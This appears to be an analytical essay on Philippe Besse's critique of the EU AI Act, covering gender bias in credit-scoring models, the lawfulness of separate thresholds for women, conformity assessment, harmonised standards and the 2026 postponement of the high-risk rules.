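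The rates alone do not show that the bank favours men. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, point out that when one group has more high earners than another, error rates will usually differ even if the system treats people with the same risk alike. Imagine 1,000 women and 1,000 men whose scores, either 0.6 or 0.1, are their true chances of a high income. The bank approves the 100 women and 400 men who score 0.6. Those approved include 40 of the 850 low-income women (4.7%) and 160 of the 700 low-income men (22.9%). The false positive ratio is 0.21, almost the same as Besse's 0.20, although sex played no part in any decision. A ratio that low is still a good reason to examine a system.

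### Lowering the threshold for women

Besse corrects the system by training separate models for women and men, then lowering the score a woman needs for a favourable decision. The threshold stays at 0.5 for men and falls to 0.3 for women in the random forest and 0.2 in the simplified tree. He chose these values on the validation set to make the false positive rates roughly equal. The lower threshold accounts for most of the correction. In the 2020 paper, separate models alone reduced the gap only modestly, whereas adjusting the threshold could raise DI to 0.8.

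Besse defends this as a justified amount of positive discrimination. It raises women's chances instead of lowering men's, and it reduces bias at all three levels at once. The bank's predictions become less accurate and it makes more risky loans to women, but it can explain its decisions to clients and say something concrete about its ethics.

Some of these benefits are smaller than they look. The error rates for men and women move closer together largely because the system now makes more mistakes about women. Men lose nothing only if the bank can lend to everyone it approves; if it has a fixed amount to lend, each additional loan to a woman may displace one to a man.

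The accuracy lost through correction also depends on the dataset. Ding and colleagues reconstructed it with income cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000. Equalising the rates of favourable decisions reduced accuracy considerably more with a cut-off near $25,000, close to the median income of the time, than with one near $50,000. In newer census data, the effect of corrections also varied greatly between US states. More than 300 papers on fairness had used the 1994 records by 2021, so many results in the field depend on the dataset in the same way.

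Besse calls the example a toy and hopes that researchers will soon have better data. The records contain no loans, and nobody knows which of these people would have repaid one. They also include ethnic origin as an input. According to the European Parliament's summary of the new consumer credit directive, credit assessments in the EU should not use special categories of personal data such as this. The example demonstrates the method well, but its numbers are no guide to what a European bank would lose by correcting for discrimination today.

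### The risk of over-indebtedness

In a 2021 article on bank credit, Goglin argued for looking only at whether error rates differ by sex. According to Besse, Goglin's argument was that also correcting the systemic bias would push women into over-indebtedness. Besse replies that Goglin forgets the false positives and false negatives, and that considering all the levels together avoids a somewhat "paternalistic" position.

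Of 1,000 women, the simplified tree wrongly refuses about 48 of the 116 with high incomes and wrongly approves about 14 of the 884 with low incomes. Raising women's false positive rate to the men's 8.1% would bring the wrongful approvals to about 72, an increase of 58, while at most 48 more women with high incomes could be approved. Goglin's worry is therefore reasonable. But the tree also wrongly approves about 55 of every 1,000 men, so Besse can fairly ask why only women need protection from loans they may not be able to repay.

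European law addresses both concerns. Under Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225*, which has applied since 20 November 2026, lenders must assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness. ACPR observes that banking rules often protect customers by having the bank refrain from lending, while the AI Act emphasizes the risk of exclusion more. The census data cannot settle the dispute, because whether a loan ruins someone depends on its size and terms as well as on income.

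### Are separate thresholds lawful?

With the corrected tree, a woman with a score of 0.25 gets a loan and a man with 0.45 does not. A refused man could call this direct discrimination, meaning less favourable treatment because of sex. The EU's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) requires equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services. In insurance and related financial services, it forbids differences in individuals' premiums and benefits that result from using sex as a factor. It originally let member states make exceptions, but the EU's Court of Justice annulled that provision in its 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling (European Commission, 2015). For credit, Directive (EU) 2023/2225 bans discriminatory conditions and allows different conditions only where objective criteria justify them.

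The bank could answer that the lower threshold is positive action, a measure to make up for past disadvantage. Weerts and colleagues think this defence would probably fail, because thresholds that differ by group work like quotas, and the Court has been strict about quotas in employment:

- In *Kalanke* it rejected a rule that gave equally qualified women automatic priority.
- In *Marschall* it accepted such a preference because an individual man's circumstances could still outweigh it.
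- In *Abrahamsson* it rejected the appointment of a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

Preference can thus break a tie, but it cannot be automatic. Weerts and colleagues suggest that scores within, say, 0.05 of each other might count as a tie. Besse's thresholds differ by 0.2 or 0.3 and apply automatically. A court might treat loans differently from jobs, but the employment cases offer little support for the bank's use of these thresholds.

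The stage at which the designer intervenes may matter too. *Badeck*, another employment case, concerned a policy that took effect before candidates were ranked. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) infers from the contrast with *Marschall* that corrections to the data or the training are easier to justify than changes to finished scores. The paper questions whether this distinction makes sense. If courts adopt it, however, Besse's correction would be the hardest kind to defend, because it changes finished scores.

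Weerts and colleagues also offer a more promising defence, that a designer who corrects biased measurements or fixes a model that is less accurate for one group is preventing discrimination and not giving anyone preference. A Dutch human rights body took a similar view of the dating app Breeze. It found that the company had to stop its algorithm from disadvantaging dark-skinned and non-Dutch users, and that doing so was not preferential treatment.

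Besse's example does not fit this defence well. The tree is more accurate for women than for men, and he explains the income gap by hours and seniority, which are real differences and not errors in the data. The defence would be stronger if income were a poor measure of creditworthiness, for example because women repay more reliably than men with the same income. But then the natural remedy would be to predict repayment itself, which might make a separate threshold for women unnecessary.

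The 2020 paper warns that the law may treat separate thresholds as unfair, and Besse's slides (2022) list such corrections as possible but without a legal framework.

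## Who checks compliance, and where the text is vague or silent

A bank that sets a lower threshold for women has to justify it in the technical documentation, but usually nobody outside the provider reads that documentation before the system goes into use. The main exception is when the system is part of a regulated product.

### Two routes to the CE marking

Most Annex III systems, including credit scores, follow a procedure called internal control, which the provider carries out alone:

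1. It checks that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, testing, data and later monitoring, meets Article 17.
2. It examines its own technical documentation and decides whether the system meets the requirements on data, accuracy, oversight and so on.
3. It checks that the design process and the monitoring plan match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

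A product-related system goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, which then also covers the AI requirements. For many medical devices, for example, this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the task. The notified body can examine the training and test data, ask for more tests or run its own, and as a last resort inspect the model itself. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

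Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. A notified body must assess systems for remote identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses internal control. Some product laws offer manufacturers a similar choice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that adding a high-risk AI system to a product does not remove this option, as long as the standards also cover all the AI requirements. Besse's summary of the draft, in which a third party certifies every product-related system, is therefore stricter than the current law.

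The provider may also decide that the requirements do not apply. Article 6(3), which the 2021 draft did not contain, exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow preparatory task. The provider must document that judgement, and authorities can ask to see it. Systems that score individuals' credit do not qualify, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

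### The lift and the credit score

Besse found it rather astonishing that the draft required third-party certification for a basic lift with rudimentary logical "AI" but not for systems used in justice, employment or credit, even though these pose real risks to fundamental rights.

The lift is now a poor example because software that only follows rules written by people no longer counts as AI under the Act, and the 2026 regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component. That definition now excludes a learning program that merely shortens waiting times, but still covers one whose failure could endanger passengers. Besse's contrast still holds for the second kind of program and for medical devices. An outside body will often check these, but none has to check software that helps a judge apply the law.

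Recital 125, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, explains that the Act limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience in product safety and other AI systems carry different risks. Besse would accept part of this, since he stresses that an auditor needs very advanced skills to detect failings, intentional or not. Experience in certifying brakes, for example, does not qualify someone to judge whether a disparate impact of 0.7 is acceptable.

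A shortage of qualified certifiers is a reason to train more, though, and doesn't justify leaving credit scores unchecked indefinitely. Article 43 lets the Commission extend third-party assessment to other Annex III systems without a new law, but the preparations so far don't suggest that it will. The 2026 regulation added a list of the types of system that notified bodies can apply to assess, and the only Annex III systems on it are the three biometric types.

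Without an outside check beforehand, much depends on inspections afterwards. Besse noted in 2022 that these would require each state to appoint a competent authority and give it the means to act. He cited a proposal by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to make the national data protection authority the supervisor of AI. When lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, one reason they gave was the delay in setting up national authorities.

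### Measuring and reducing bias

Besse counted 16 references to non-discrimination in the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. He found the principle in the recitals of the draft AI Act, but not explicitly in its articles. The draft required providers to look for bias, but it did not specify how to measure it or require anyone to reduce it. Besse regretted that this left correcting bias to the designer's discretion.

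The adopted Act partly fills this gap. Article 10(2)(f) now covers biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Point (g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them, so a provider can no longer merely record a disparate impact of 0.38. But the Act still prescribes no bias metric or threshold, so one provider may report disparate impact and another the error ratio.

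The duty also appears in an article about data sets. Someone who examined only the data would not see that a model makes the disadvantage worse, as logistic regression did in Besse's census example.

Besse also asked whether monitoring how a system treats different groups would require people's consent to the use of sensitive data. Article 4a, which already applies, does not require consent, because it treats bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest. Among other conditions, the organisation must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, pseudonymise the records and restrict access to them. The 2026 regulation also extended this permission to systems that are not high-risk, but it does not require their providers to look for bias.

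Two of the conditions are hard to reconcile with what Besse wants. The organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, but Besse wants monitoring to continue throughout the system's life. It must also keep the data from other parties, which, read literally, could exclude an independent auditor. Both problems affect a test for bias by ethnic origin, but not a comparison of women and men, because EU law does not class sex as a special category of data.

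### What an affected person can do

Besse's broadest criticism was that the draft protected the deployer rather than the affected person. A bank's client, for example, could rely only on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions and lets a person contest them before a human. Whether the client received a useful explanation depended on the loan officer's skill and professional ethics.

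The final Act adds several protections:

- Under Article 26, deployers of Annex III systems must tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them.
- Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, this covers public authorities and those who evaluate creditworthiness or insurance prices.
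- Article 85 allows anyone who suspects a breach of the Act to complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices systems already in use.
- Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation from the deployer when an Annex III system contributed to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

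Besse's claim that the text ignores the affected person is therefore out of date, but his concern about discrimination still applies. A refused applicant can learn that income and working hours counted most against her, but not how often the bank refuses other women. Article 85 does not entitle her to compensation or a new decision. Her complaint informs the authority's work, but she would have to bring any discrimination claim under other laws.

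### Who may read the documentation

Paired testing fails when other variables act as proxies for sex, so Besse concluded that only a rigorous audit of the documentation can protect people from algorithmic discrimination. He therefore asked who besides the deployer would have access to the documentation, and expected each member state to legislate on this access.

The draft covered more than he suggests. Its Article 64 gave public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation on Annex III systems when they needed it for their work. Article 77 of the final Act keeps this power and mentions the right to non-discrimination. In 2026 the European Union changed the procedure, and these bodies now send their requests to the market surveillance authority. That authority must respond without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the file from the provider or deployer. The extra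 step could slow an investigation, but the bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

Affected persons, journalists and researchers have no such access. A refused applicant has to persuade an authority to look at the file, and then depends on the authority having staff who can interpret a confidence interval.

### Environmental cost

Besse's objection that the draft left energy use to voluntary codes remains largely valid. He pointed out that the Act's own logging duty has an environmental impact, because someone has to store the records.

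The codes are still voluntary under Article 95 (Article 69 in the draft). Article 40 also requires the Commission to request standards documents on improving resource use, including the energy use of high-risk systems. The European standards committee for AI, JTC 21, has published a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. But nobody has to apply a standard, and a provider can put the CE marking on a high-risk system without calculating its energy use.

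### Can standards fill the gaps?

Lawmakers left much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission asks European standards organisations such as CEN and CENELEC to write. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Other providers may prove compliance in their own way.

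Besse doubted that this process would produce a measure of bias. He thought the authorities were unlikely to choose among the competing indicators and expected them to focus on the performance of product-related systems.

His example was the LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, which created its own AI certification in 2021. The LNE certifies a company's process for designing AI systems rather than the finished product, because nobody had yet written the standards needed to certify products. Such a certificate can show that a team has a procedure for detecting bias, but not that its credit scoring is fair to women.

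EN 18286, the first European standard written to support the Act, is also about process, in this case quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. Publication alone creates no presumption of conformity, and a standards catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), described the standard as "Not Harmonized" in June.

The others are late. According to slides from the Council of the EU, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later moved to August 2026. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for two of these drafts, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, give later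 dates, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft in May.

| Subject | Stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Published July 2026 |
| Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |

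JTC 21's programme also includes a standard on managing bias, so Besse may have been too pessimistic about whether anyone would take up the subject. With a common method, providers would calculate disparate impact and its confidence interval in the same way, and an inspector could compare their results. But deciding how much disparity is acceptable requires a judgement about justice, and EU courts decide discrimination cases on their individual circumstances. Following a standard also gives a provider a presumption of conformity only under the AI Act, so the provider can still lose a discrimination case.

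Besse took up this problem with the lawyer Céline Castets-Renard in a 2022 book chapter, whose title describes a search for fundamental rights "in the land of compliance" (*au pays de la conformité*). According to Besse, the chapter analyses the draft's regime of *ex ante* responsibility, the duties that apply before an AI system goes on the market. It places that regime between self-regulation, certification and standardisation, and examines how the resulting rules are supposed to defend fundamental rights.

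Who writes the standards is also disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the Commission had not done enough to make the work of the private bodies that write them transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards and is working to involve civil society more, but urged it to press for greater transparency. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct and leaves open whether technical committees should settle questions of rights at all.

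### The *La Croix* article

Besse returned to the Act in the newspaper *La Croix* on 14 May 2024, a week before the Council's final vote. *Intelligence artificielle*, which he wrote with the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier and the journalist Juliette Duquesne, is mostly about the wider effects of AI, such as standardised behaviour, dependence on machines and pollution. The three welcome the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work but are much harsher on the law than Besse was in 2022, when he called the draft a notable advance in transparency.

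They write that the Act provides for no conformity check before systems are deployed in areas such as health, employment, justice and credit. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a provider must complete the internal control procedure before selling the system and can be penalised for signing a false declaration. If they mean an independent check, the claim is right for most Annex III systems but not for biometric systems or many medical devices.

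The authors also predict that the Act will be really effective only for systems in products that are already subject to controls, such as transport, toys and health devices. This fits toys and medical devices but mostly not transport, because cars, trains and aircraft are in Section B of Annex I, and the Act's requirements apply to them mainly through sector-specific laws. For credit or hiring systems, whether the prediction holds depends on how well national authorities do their work, which nobody could know in 2024.

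Finally, they argue that intensive lobbying partly emptied the law of its content, but they give no example of a provision that lobbyists removed or weakened. Several changes since the 2021 draft strengthened the law, including the duty to mitigate bias and the right to an explanation, although the exemption in Article 6(3) gave providers a new way to avoid high-risk classification.

### The postponement of 2026

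Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules before they took effect. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to product-related systems from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Commission had proposed linking the delay to when standards and other support would be ready. As A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, the final text sets fixed dates instead. Providers can therefore plan, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again. If the logging standard appears as scheduled at the end of May 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply it.

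The regulation also changed some of the duties. Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger firms, may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. This matters to anyone who, like Besse, relies on that documentation. The Commission may limit particular requirements for product-related systems where product law protects people equally well. Machinery moved to Section B of Annex I, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

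Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments from the opposite position to Besse, because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and a way for Brussels to gain time. The delay does have consequences for affected persons. The right to an explanation in Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A client refused a loan before then may therefore find it hard to invoke this right.

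High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using a credit score introduced in November 2027 without the provider ever carrying out the Act's conformity assessment. Banks retrain such models regularly, and the Act does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.
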